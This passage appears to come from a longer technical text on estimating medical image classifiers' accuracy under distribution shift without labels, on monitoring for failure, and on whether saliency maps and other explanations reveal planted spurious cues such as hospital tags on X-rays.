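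Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Without assumptions about the classifier itself, one can work out its accuracy on new data only if the assumptions about the shift determine how likely each diagnosis is for each scan. Anyone who knew those probabilities could already build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is, in general, as hard as making the diagnoses.

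### Four methods and what they assume

The simplest method uses the network's stated confidence. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the confidence *q* is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the network's output. If the network is well calibrated on the *M* new scans, its average confidence equals its accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*_M) / *M*

Networks are usually overconfident, so engineers first apply temperature scaling, which divides the final total *z* by a number *T*. With *T* = 2, a total of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%. They can choose the *T* that makes average confidence equal accuracy on labelled scans from the training source, then use that *T* at the new hospital.

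That correction may not suit the new hospital. The network described earlier, which had learned to flag every X-ray with a portable machine's marker, was perfectly calibrated at the training hospital, so the correction would leave it unchanged. At the second hospital, where the marker had nothing to do with pneumonia, its average confidence would be about 96% but its accuracy would be 66%.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence instead. The user finds a threshold *t* such that the share of labelled scans with confidence above *t* equals the network's accuracy on those scans. The estimated accuracy at the new hospital is the share of its scans with confidence above *t*. Here is the calculation with ten labelled scans and ten new ones, each list sorted by confidence.

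| Confidence, labelled scans | Was the network right? | Confidence, new scans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | Yes | 0.94 |
| 0.96 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.86 |
| 0.91 | Yes | 0.81 |
| 0.88 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 0.84 | No | 0.64 |
| 0.77 | Yes | 0.61 |
| 0.66 | Yes | 0.57 |
| 0.58 | No | 0.52 |

The network was right on eight of the ten labelled scans, so the threshold is set at 0.70, which leaves eight scans above it. Six of the ten new scans are above 0.70, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. One labelled scan above the threshold was wrong and one below it was right, but these mistakes cancel out in the count. The method assumes that such mistakes will also cancel out at the new hospital.

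Average confidence on the same new scans is 76%. On the labelled scans it was 85%, about 5 points higher than the true accuracy. Subtracting those 5 points from 76% gives 71%. Three reasonable calculations therefore give 76%, 71% and 60%, and without labels the hospital can't tell which is closest to the true accuracy.

Importance weighting starts from the labelled scans and counts each one more or less heavily, depending on how common such scans are at the new hospital:

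estimated accuracy = average of *w*(*x*) × *c*(*x*) over the labelled scans

Here *c*(*x*) is 1 if the network was right about scan *x* and 0 if not, and *w*(*x*) is how common scans like *x* are at the new hospital divided by how common they are in the labelled set. In the pneumonia example, patches went from 18% of X-rays to 34%, so X-rays with a patch get a weight of 1.9 and those without get 0.8. The resulting estimate is 82%, which is correct for the older patients. The correct figure for the outbreak is 90%, which we would get by weighting by diagnosis instead of appearance. No two real scans are alike, so it is also hard to say how common "scans like *x*" are. In their comparison of methods, Garg and colleagues grouped images by the network's confidence.

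A hospital can also estimate the error rate by comparing two copies of a network that differ only in their random seed and measuring the share of scans on which they disagree. This works only if disagreements are as common as mistakes. If both copies rely on the marker, they will agree on wrong answers. If one copy relies on the marker and the other on the lungs, they will disagree about roughly 34% of patients at the second hospital. That matches the error rate of the copy that relies on the marker, but the other copy is wrong for only 2%.

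Garg and colleagues compared these methods on everyday photographs and other non-medical data. The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

| Test images | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other pictures of the same objects (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
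| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, kinds not seen in training | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was clearly the best method, but every method did much worse when the data contained new subtypes of the same categories. A hospital would be in that position if its patients had a form of a disease that was missing from the training data.

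Thresholded confidence can still give correct estimates when a classifier uses some kinds of shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved this for a simple model with one genuine sign of the class and one misleading cue. If the classifier relies at least partly on the genuine sign, its confidence falls whenever the two conflict, and the estimate stays correct however often the cue misleads. The proof assumes that the genuine sign separates the classes perfectly and is just as pronounced in the new data. If the new data lacks the most pronounced cases, the estimate is too high.

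### Predicting from the pattern across many networks

Another approach uses the tendency of networks with higher test accuracy to also be more accurate on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* found that this relationship was sometimes very close. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and on a new set of photographs collected in the same way, a straight line had an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. For 162 models tested on later satellite images, R² was 0.984. These fits rescale accuracy so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Changing a network's design, training time or amount of training data generally moved it along the line.

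A hospital could estimate a network's accuracy on its own scans from the published test score if it knew the line relating the two. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that fitting this line takes labelled data from the new source, which the hospital lacks. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree with each other lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so the hospital can use agreement rates to estimate the line.

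Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of scans from the training source and 80% at the new hospital, and another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. Ignoring the rescaling, each one-point drop in agreement at the training source corresponds to a 1.5-point drop at the new hospital. If accuracy follows the same line, a network with 88% accuracy on its held-out test set should have about 77% at the new hospital. If the agreement rates don't fall on a line, the user knows not to trust the method. The method needs several networks trained for the same task, so a hospital that has bought a single product would have to ask the manufacturer to run it.

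*Agreement-on-the-Line* does not claim that the pattern is universal, and one of the clearest exceptions is medical. *Accuracy on the Line* tested networks on finding tumour in images of breast cancer tissue, first from several hospitals and then from a hospital absent from the training data, where the staining and imaging were different. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each network over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on heavily altered copies of the images removed much of it, but not all.

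The relationship can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers trained networks on digits and satellite images that contained misleading cues, and gave some of the images wrong labels. Networks that scored higher on the test also did better on shifted data when few labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were. For the satellite images, stopping training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) also reports reversals. Medical labels contain errors too, since radiologists often disagree even with their own earlier readings, so a hospital shouldn't assume that networks with higher test accuracy will do better on its scans.

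### MOVAL and its tests on medical images

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool designed to estimate sensitivity and other measures as well as accuracy.

Sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy because it depends on rare cases. Suppose a network flags some skin lesions as melanoma, and its calibrated probabilities for those lesions add up to 40 expected melanomas. It leaves 1,000 other lesions unflagged and gives each a 1% chance of melanoma, which implies about 10 missed melanomas. The estimated sensitivity is 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. If the true chance for an unflagged lesion is 3%, the network has missed about 30 melanomas and its sensitivity is 57%. An error of 2 percentage points in the probabilities for unflagged lesions therefore makes the accuracy estimate wrong by about 2 points and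 the sensitivity estimate wrong by 23.

Ordinary temperature scaling makes this worse, because it applies one correction to every class. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a correction that is right on average can still be wrong for both. MOVAL uses class-wise calibration, which gives each predicted class its own temperature or threshold. To estimate accuracy, it adjusts the network's average confidence on lesions classified as melanoma until it matches the fraction of those classifications that were correct in the labelled data. It also averages the results from several confidence measures.

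Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on three classification tasks. For one, they trained a network on one collection of skin-lesion photographs and tested it on seven others from different institutions. The other two used sets of small everyday photographs that the researchers had made unbalanced and then degraded artificially. The table shows the average error of MOVAL's estimates, in points out of 100. Precision is the share of cases the network assigns to a class that belong to it, and the F1-score combines precision and sensitivity in one number.

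| Measure | Average of all three tasks | Skin lesions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.09 | 3.9 |
| AUC | 8.08 | 14.7 |
| F1-score | 14.81 | 23.2 |
| Sensitivity | 15.84 | 23.0 |
| Precision | 24.10 | 18.7 |

MOVAL did better than the best earlier methods on all five measures. For instance, their average error was 4.86 points for accuracy and 20.63 for F1-score. But two-thirds of each average comes from everyday photographs, and for every measure except precision the errors were larger on skin lesions. Li and colleagues also used a different combination of methods for each task and measure, so a hospital with a new task might get less accurate estimates.

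The team also tested MOVAL on networks that outline structures in MRI scans, where the F1-score measures how well the network's outline overlaps with an expert's. On scans from new sites or scanners, MOVAL's estimates of the F1-score were off by an average of 1.6 points for the prostate and 2.6 for the heart, which is accurate enough to be useful. For brain damage after a stroke, the average error was 25.5 points across 12 new scanners. It was only 2.1 points on brain scans that the researchers had altered themselves, so testing on simulated changes would not have revealed the problem with real ones.

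### Using such estimates to decide on deployment

An average error of 4 points in estimated accuracy may be small enough for some decisions. If a hospital requires 85% accuracy and the estimate is 95%, the network probably passes. However, accuracy is often the wrong requirement. One of the seven outside skin collections contained only 4,331 ordinary moles and 34 melanomas. A program that called every lesion a mole would be 99% accurate on that collection but miss every melanoma.

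The hospital would do better to set a minimum sensitivity, but the estimates here are too rough to show whether a network meets it. If the minimum is 85% and MOVAL's estimate is 90%, the true sensitivity would be only 67% if the estimate were 23 points too high. That 23-point error is an average over several kinds of lesion, including very rare ones. The error for melanoma alone may be smaller, but it would still be reckless to deploy a network based on such an estimate.

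Checking a small labelled sample can be more informative than the best estimate made without labels. To measure precision, a specialist could check 100 randomly chosen scans that the network has flagged, which gives a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Measuring sensitivity takes more work because the sample must also include unflagged scans. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift is severe, and present MOVAL as an aid to the usual validation. They designed it for changes of scanner or imaging method, and advise users to check that doctors at both hospitals assign labels in the same way and that the patients are similar. Low estimated performance is a good reason to investigate before deployment, but the network may still be unsafe even if the estimate is high.

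### Partial labels and faulty data

Some hospitals do have labels, but only for certain patients. A patient gets a biopsy because a doctor already suspected cancer, so a network's score on biopsied patients may say little about everyone else. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with this problem and covariate shift together. If *L* is the network's penalty on a labelled patient, its expected penalty at the new hospital is the average over the original hospital's patients of

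(*p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*)) × (*D* / *π*(*x*)) × *L*

where *D* is 1 if the patient has a label and 0 if not, and *π*(*x*) is the chance that a patient with recorded details *x* gets one. Suppose doctors biopsied one in five patients of a certain type, and this type is twice as common at the new hospital. Each biopsied patient then counts ten times, five times to stand in for those without a biopsy and twice again for the change of hospital.

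The formula is correct only if four conditions hold. Doctors' choice of whom to test must not depend on anything relevant that is missing from the records, such as a lump a doctor felt but didn't write down. Patients with the same details must have the same risk at both hospitals. Every type of patient must have some chance of getting a label, and no type can be vastly more common at the new hospital than at the old one. The first two conditions can't be tested with the available data. Ulichney and Coston's full method adds a correction for errors in the estimated weights. In experiments on intensive care records, it tracked the true penalty more closely than methods that dealt with only one of the two problems.

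The data may also change for reasons unrelated to the patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a music streaming service that predicts which customers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a software fault has replaced some records with zeros. Importance weighting assumes that the customers have changed. Another method, optimal transport, matches new records to old ones and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same, as they would after a software fault. The table shows how far each estimate of the F1-score was from the true value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

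| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate for the kind of change it assumes and worse than doing nothing for the other. Software faults can also change the images, as when black and white were reversed in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, though the patients' lungs were unaffected. Leest and colleagues recommend recording such faults and reproducing them on labelled data. For the X-rays, a tester could reverse the brightness of labelled images and measure the network's accuracy instead of estimating it.

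### Choosing between networks

A hospital choosing the best of several networks needs only their ranking, not their exact accuracy. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, tried to rank six foundation models by how well they detect pneumonia on X-rays from the PadChest collection. Foundation models are large networks that are trained on broad collections of data and can be adapted to particular tasks.

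One method sorts the unlabelled X-rays into groups by the model's output and checks whether each group comes mostly from one kind of patient, diseased or healthy. It first labels a group "healthy", trains a small classifier on that group and known pneumonia cases, and measures how well the classifier performs on labelled X-rays from elsewhere. Then it labels the same group "pneumonia" and repeats the test with known healthy cases. If the classifier performs much better with one label than with the other, the group probably contains mostly one kind of patient. A model that produces many such groups gets a high score.

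When the researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true order for all three sources of labelled data. With six models, this means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. The much simpler method of ranking the models by their AUC on held-out data from the labelled source gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. The new method's advantage was clearest when labels were scarce. With only 100 held-out X-rays from the NIH collection, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for the simpler method.

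The experiment covers one disease and one new collection. The researchers adjusted the share of pneumonia cases in PadChest to match the labelled source, which a hospital without labels could not do, though they say the method doesn't require this step. Even with a correct ranking, the hospital would not know whether the best of the six was good enough to use.

### Detecting failure during use

A network may also begin to fail after it has passed every test, for example when a hospital replaces its scanners. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor that looks for such harmful changes. D3M replaces the network's last layer with one that produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. For each batch of cases, it draws many alternative sets of answers from this range and records the highest rate at which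 any set disagrees with the network's main answers. It first does this on familiar cases to establish a normal range of rates, then raises an alarm if a new batch's rate would fall in the top 10% of that range.

With images of tissue from a new hospital, the monitor detected the problem 89% of the time from batches of 10 images and 99% from batches of 50. On heart disease records, it detected only 69% of failures with 50 patients, and the rate varied widely between runs. An older method, Detectron, did better on the heart records, but it has to keep the training data and retrain during use. That may be impossible for a hospital that can't hold another hospital's patient records.

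Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the monitor avoids raising alarms when the data changes in ways that don't hurt performance. A network trained on hospital records from before 2018 predicted deaths about as well in later years, and the monitor raised few alarms. When they trained a network on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with progressively more older patients, its performance fell and the monitor detected the change.

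False alarms could still be a nuisance, since a hospital that checked one batch a day at the 10% setting would get about 36 a year even if nothing was wrong. Missed failures are more dangerous. The alternative answers all come from one network with only its last layer varied, so if the earlier layers respond to a scanner's marker instead of the lungs, the alternatives may all be wrong together and the monitor may not raise an alarm.

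## Experiments that test explanations on networks with known faults

A hospital can use labelled tests and estimates made without labels to find out that a network will do badly, but these don't show which features the network relies on. Explanation methods might, but they are hard to check because nobody knows which features an ordinary network actually uses. Some researchers have therefore built networks with a fault they chose and tested whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation that work quite differently in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

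### How the explanations work

A saliency map uses the same calculus as training, but the program keeps the weights fixed and works out how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If *F*ₖ(*x*) is the network's final total for class *k* on image *x*, the brightness of the map at pixel *j* is

|∂*F*ₖ(*x*)/∂*x*ⱼ|

These maps are often speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image (Adebayo and colleagues used 50) and averages their gradients. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at each layer while computing the gradient, which tends to give a crisper picture. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline image *x̄*, often an all-black one, and adds up the gradients on the way from one to the other:

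(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*ₖ(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*x*ⱼ d*α*

One copy of the two-weight pneumonia network from earlier had a weight of 5.4 for a cloudy patch and 1.4 for a portable machine's marker, and the other copy had the weights swapped. The baseline here is an X-ray with neither feature. On an X-ray with both, integrated gradients correctly credits the marker with 1.4 in the first copy and 5.4 in the second. On an X-ray without a marker, the marker's value equals its baseline, so it gets no credit in either copy, and the method can't reveal how much the network relies on it.

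With concept activation, the user starts from an idea, such as "hospital tag", instead of from pixels. The user collects images that have a tag and images that don't, runs them all through the network, and records the activations *h* of one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a direction *v* that leads from "no tag" towards "tag", and the sensitivity of class *k* to the concept is

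*S* = ∇*F*ₖ(*h*) · *v*

If *S* is 3, moving the activations by 0.01 along *v* raises the total for that class by about 0.03. The best-known version, TCAV, reports the share of a class's images for which *S* is positive. Users get scores only for the concepts they think to test, so a user who doesn't think of hospital tags won't get a score for them.

The remaining method ranks the training cases by their influence on an output. Suppose developers gave training case *i* slightly more weight and retrained the network. The penalty on a test case *t* would change in proportion to

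*I*(*t*, *i*) = −*g*ₜᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

where *g*ₜ and *g*ᵢ are the gradients of the penalty on the two cases with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training penalty. For a network with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so in practice everyone approximates. Adebayo and colleagues trained a simple linear model to imitate each network and ranked the training cases for the imitation. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original's, so the rankings may miss some of what the network itself does.

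### Early checks on saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and others, 2018) introduced a test that doesn't require doctors. The tester replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys what it had learned, and redraws the saliency maps. A map that hardly changes can't show what the network learned. Some methods failed, and guided backpropagation belongs to a family whose maps barely depend on the weights in a network's later layers.

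Other researchers compared the maps with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays. Arun and colleagues (2021) found that several methods failed tests of localisation, robustness or repeatability, and Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that the maps located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated both kinds of check in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They tested two networks trained on NIH X-rays, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. They used Grad-CAM, a popular method that makes coarse maps from the activations of a late layer. Grad-CAM easily passed the randomisation test, since giving each network's last layer random weights produced maps that had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13).

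Grad-CAM did less well at localisation. On 520 abnormalities that radiologists had outlined, the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

A miss may mean that the map is wrong about the network, or that the map is right and the network really depends on something outside the outline, such as a text marker. Planting the fault removes this ambiguity because the experimenters then know what the network relies on.

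### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays into arthritis grades from 0 to 4, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. For each task, they altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag that read "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children in the pre-puberty stage.

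Training on such images doesn't guarantee that a network will use the tag, so the team measured how much each network relied on it. They took untagged images that the network had put in another class, added the tag, and recorded the share that moved to the pre-puberty class, which they called the spurious score. They counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as normal only if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

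The spurious score, like swapping the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays, is a very good way to confirm the fault without any explanation of the network. An explanation therefore adds fairly little by confirming a suspected cue, and would be much more useful if it could point to a cue that nobody suspected.

The team scored the saliency maps using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything over 0.75 as high. The known-cue measure compares a faulty network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so a high value is good. The cause-for-concern measure compares a faulty network's map with a normal network's map on images without the tag. A high value is bad because someone who looked only at ordinary images would see nothing odd about the faulty network.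 The false-alarm measure compares the same two networks on tagged images, and a high value is bad because a normal network could be mistaken for a faulty one. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Measure | Good result | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
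| Cause for concern | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored within 0.04 of the plain gradient throughout. All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. None of them gave much indication of the blur.

The false alarms are more worrying than the misses. The tag hardly affected a normal network's output, yet the network's maps of tagged images resembled the ideal map of a network that relied only on the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A sharp-edged tag probably activates many units in the early layers even if those units have little effect on later layers. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a good network.

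The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take them to mean that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag. But by their rule of thumb, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the two networks' maps of ordinary images did differ. An auditor with a single network has no normal version to compare it with, and two normal networks trained with different seeds might produce maps that differ as much. We also can't tell from the similarity score alone whether a person would notice anything.

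Concept activation raised no false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for those concepts, but not the blur. When the team tested only the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores for faulty and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. A related method, ACE, searches for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

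When the test image had a tag, a faulty network's training-case rankings had more tagged images near the top, which is a useful clue to someone who thinks to look for tags. The usual measure of quality for these rankings is the share of top-ranked training cases that belong to the same class as the test case. This measure was misleading because it went up when the network was faulty. Every tagged training image belonged to one class, so a network that matched tag to tag looked consistent.

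### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The team then gave the explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team told only one of two groups in advance about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
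|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training cases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and concept activation, since people without a warning gave the faulty network a median of 3 with either method and the normal one a 4. The explanations seem to have made them hesitate, but that doesn't show they found the fault, and an answer of 3 would not keep a faulty network out of a hospital. The participants were judging dog photographs, and 99 of the 200 had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so the result may not hold for radiologists looking at X-rays.

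### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the problem lay in the similarity measures. They generated "saliency maps" from random noise for simple drawings of shapes and scored them with the same measures. The noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, compared with 1.000 for a perfect map. The scores also have different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't show whether a saliency map is more informative than a list of training cases.

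They instead replaced the human judge with a program. The planted cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 of each to train a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a faulty or a normal network, then tested it on the remaining 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the explanations contained nothing the classifier could use. The table gives the range across the three cues.

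| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training cases | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier recognised a faulty network at least 98% of the time from saliency maps of pictures that didn't contain the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. People looking at the same maps would see nothing wrong. The maps therefore contained evidence of the fault, and Adebayo's participants may have missed similar evidence because of the limits of human eyesight.

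This method doesn't give a hospital a way to find unknown faults. Nobody had described the cue to the classifier, but it was trained on explanations from 70 networks with that same cue. To use the method on a chest X-ray product, someone would first have to guess the cue and plant it in dozens of other networks. It would be quicker to test the guess by editing some X-rays. A classifier trained on several planted cues would be far more useful if it could recognise a different one.

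### Newer methods

Several recent methods address the weaknesses that Adebayo and colleagues identified. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which can help when a network relies on cues that people can't see. OSCAR compares saliency maps from three networks. The first is the network under test, which might diagnose fluid around the lungs. The second does the same task but was trained on balanced data, in which men and women had the disease equally often. The third predicts the patient's sex. OSCAR divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each network across the whole test set. If the tested network's ranking is more similar to the sex predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network is probably using sex as a shortcut.

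On chest X-rays, brain MRI and photographs of faces, OSCAR's measures varied with how strongly the label was associated with sex in the training data, and they were stable across seeds. However, the user has to name the attribute beforehand and needs the training data to build the two comparison networks. A hospital buying a finished product won't have that data. The evidence is also correlational, and two networks can use the same part of the chest for different reasons. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that analyses of this type can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images.

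A network can also make a mistake because a cue it relies on is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognise sheep by a red patch planted in the training photographs, and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map of a misclassified sheep cannot highlight the patch, because the image doesn't contain it. The researchers instead found the training image that most influenced the mistake and mapped which of its pixels mattered, and the map highlighted the patch. This is an advance on ranking whole training images, although a bright red square is among the easiest cues to spot.

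*Attri-Net* (2024), a network designed to be interpretable, does not require anyone to choose an image to explain. For each disease, it produces one general picture of the features it associates with that disease. The researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, and the text was clearly legible in the picture for that condition. A person who had never thought about room labels could have noticed it. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for fluid in the lungs, probably because the two conditions often occur together. A cue without a recognisable shape, such as a change in contrast, would be harder to notice in these pictures.

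Looking through saliency maps one by one is slow, so SpRAy groups the maps from many images for a person to inspect. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews this approach and applies an extended version to four medical tasks. Someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a group shows a fault or a legitimate sign of disease. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy where training data were scarce and a spurious cue almost always accompanied the label. It worked poorly on complex features and on very small groups of exceptions. In a hospital, these rare exceptions are often the patients whom a shortcut would harm. Methods that use explanations to repair a network did better in the same study, and they generally outperformed methods that don't use explanations. The most consistent one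 added altered images to the training data.

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a saliency map is only a measurement, whereas an explanation is a statement about what the network does and should be tested like any scientific hypothesis. The paper proposes a test in which a model that handles both images and text follows the written explanation to score patches of an image, and researchers compare its scores with the network's actual outputs. If the explanation predicts the outputs badly, it is wrong or incomplete. This is the right kind of test for forecasting failures, provided some patches are unlike the training data. A false explanation can predict well on familiar images, just as the marker rule and the lung rule agreed on every scan at the training hospital.

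### Planted faults and ordinary mistakes

Planted faults are simpler than natural ones. Adebayo's faulty networks relied almost completely on a single cue, tied to one class and confined to a known part of the image. The COVID-19 networks described earlier seem to have had many interchangeable shortcuts. A natural shortcut may also be in the same part of the image as the signs of disease, as the size of the optic disc is in glaucoma.

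A method that misses a crude planted cue is unlikely to find a subtle natural one, so failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. There are exceptions, because specialists can sometimes recognize a natural cue. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, tested the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays partly because of what saliency maps showed.

Chapagai and colleagues tested saliency maps on ordinary mistakes, with no planted cue. Their two networks read X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. If saliency maps are a useful safeguard, maps for false alarms should highlight areas outside the chest more often than maps for correct findings. To measure this, the team divided the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the image the chest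 occupied, so a map spread evenly over the image would score 1.

For the convolutional network, correct flags and false alarms both typically scored about 1.6. Separating them by this score gave an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. Separating them by the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold, gave 0.61 to 0.69. Adding the map score to a confidence-based detector tuned at the NIH never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01 for either network at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more false alarms after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were associated with fewer.

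This is not very surprising in hindsight, because a network that wrongly reports pneumonia is usually responding to something in the chest that resembles it, so the map highlights the chest. The test is also narrow, since it reduces each map to a single number. A network that relied on chest drains would score well, even though a radiologist might recognise the drain in the map at once.

In the study's most severe failure, the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford, while its AUC for the same condition stayed above 0.82. This failure was unrelated to which parts of the image the network used. Resetting the threshold using a sample of local labelled scans fixes it.

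### Clinicians and a biased model

In practice, the person looking at the map will often be a doctor treating a patient, and regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors catch a network's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used written case descriptions and chest X-rays to judge whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to MDedge, they judged two cases without AI, six with AI and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

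Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so its saliency map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. A member of the team told Axios that another model associated heart failure with being overweight, and that its map highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023). Half of the clinicians saw the maps. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and the table shows how it changed.

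| | Prediction alone | Prediction with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the maps, clinicians regained about 2 of the 11 points they lost when using the biased model, but this difference could easily be due to chance (margin of error −2.7 to 7.2 points). Even if the true benefit were 7.2 points, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model and its maps than with no AI.

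These were good conditions for noticing a fault, because the maps highlighted bones and fat when the question was about lungs. Most natural shortcuts would be much less obvious. But a clinician still had to know what the coloured area meant and conclude that the prediction was worthless, all while thinking about the patient. The experiment used written cases, and clinicians with a real patient might have been more careful or more rushed. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions. Someone who worked with the model for months might have noticed that it kept diagnosing pneumonia in the elderly.

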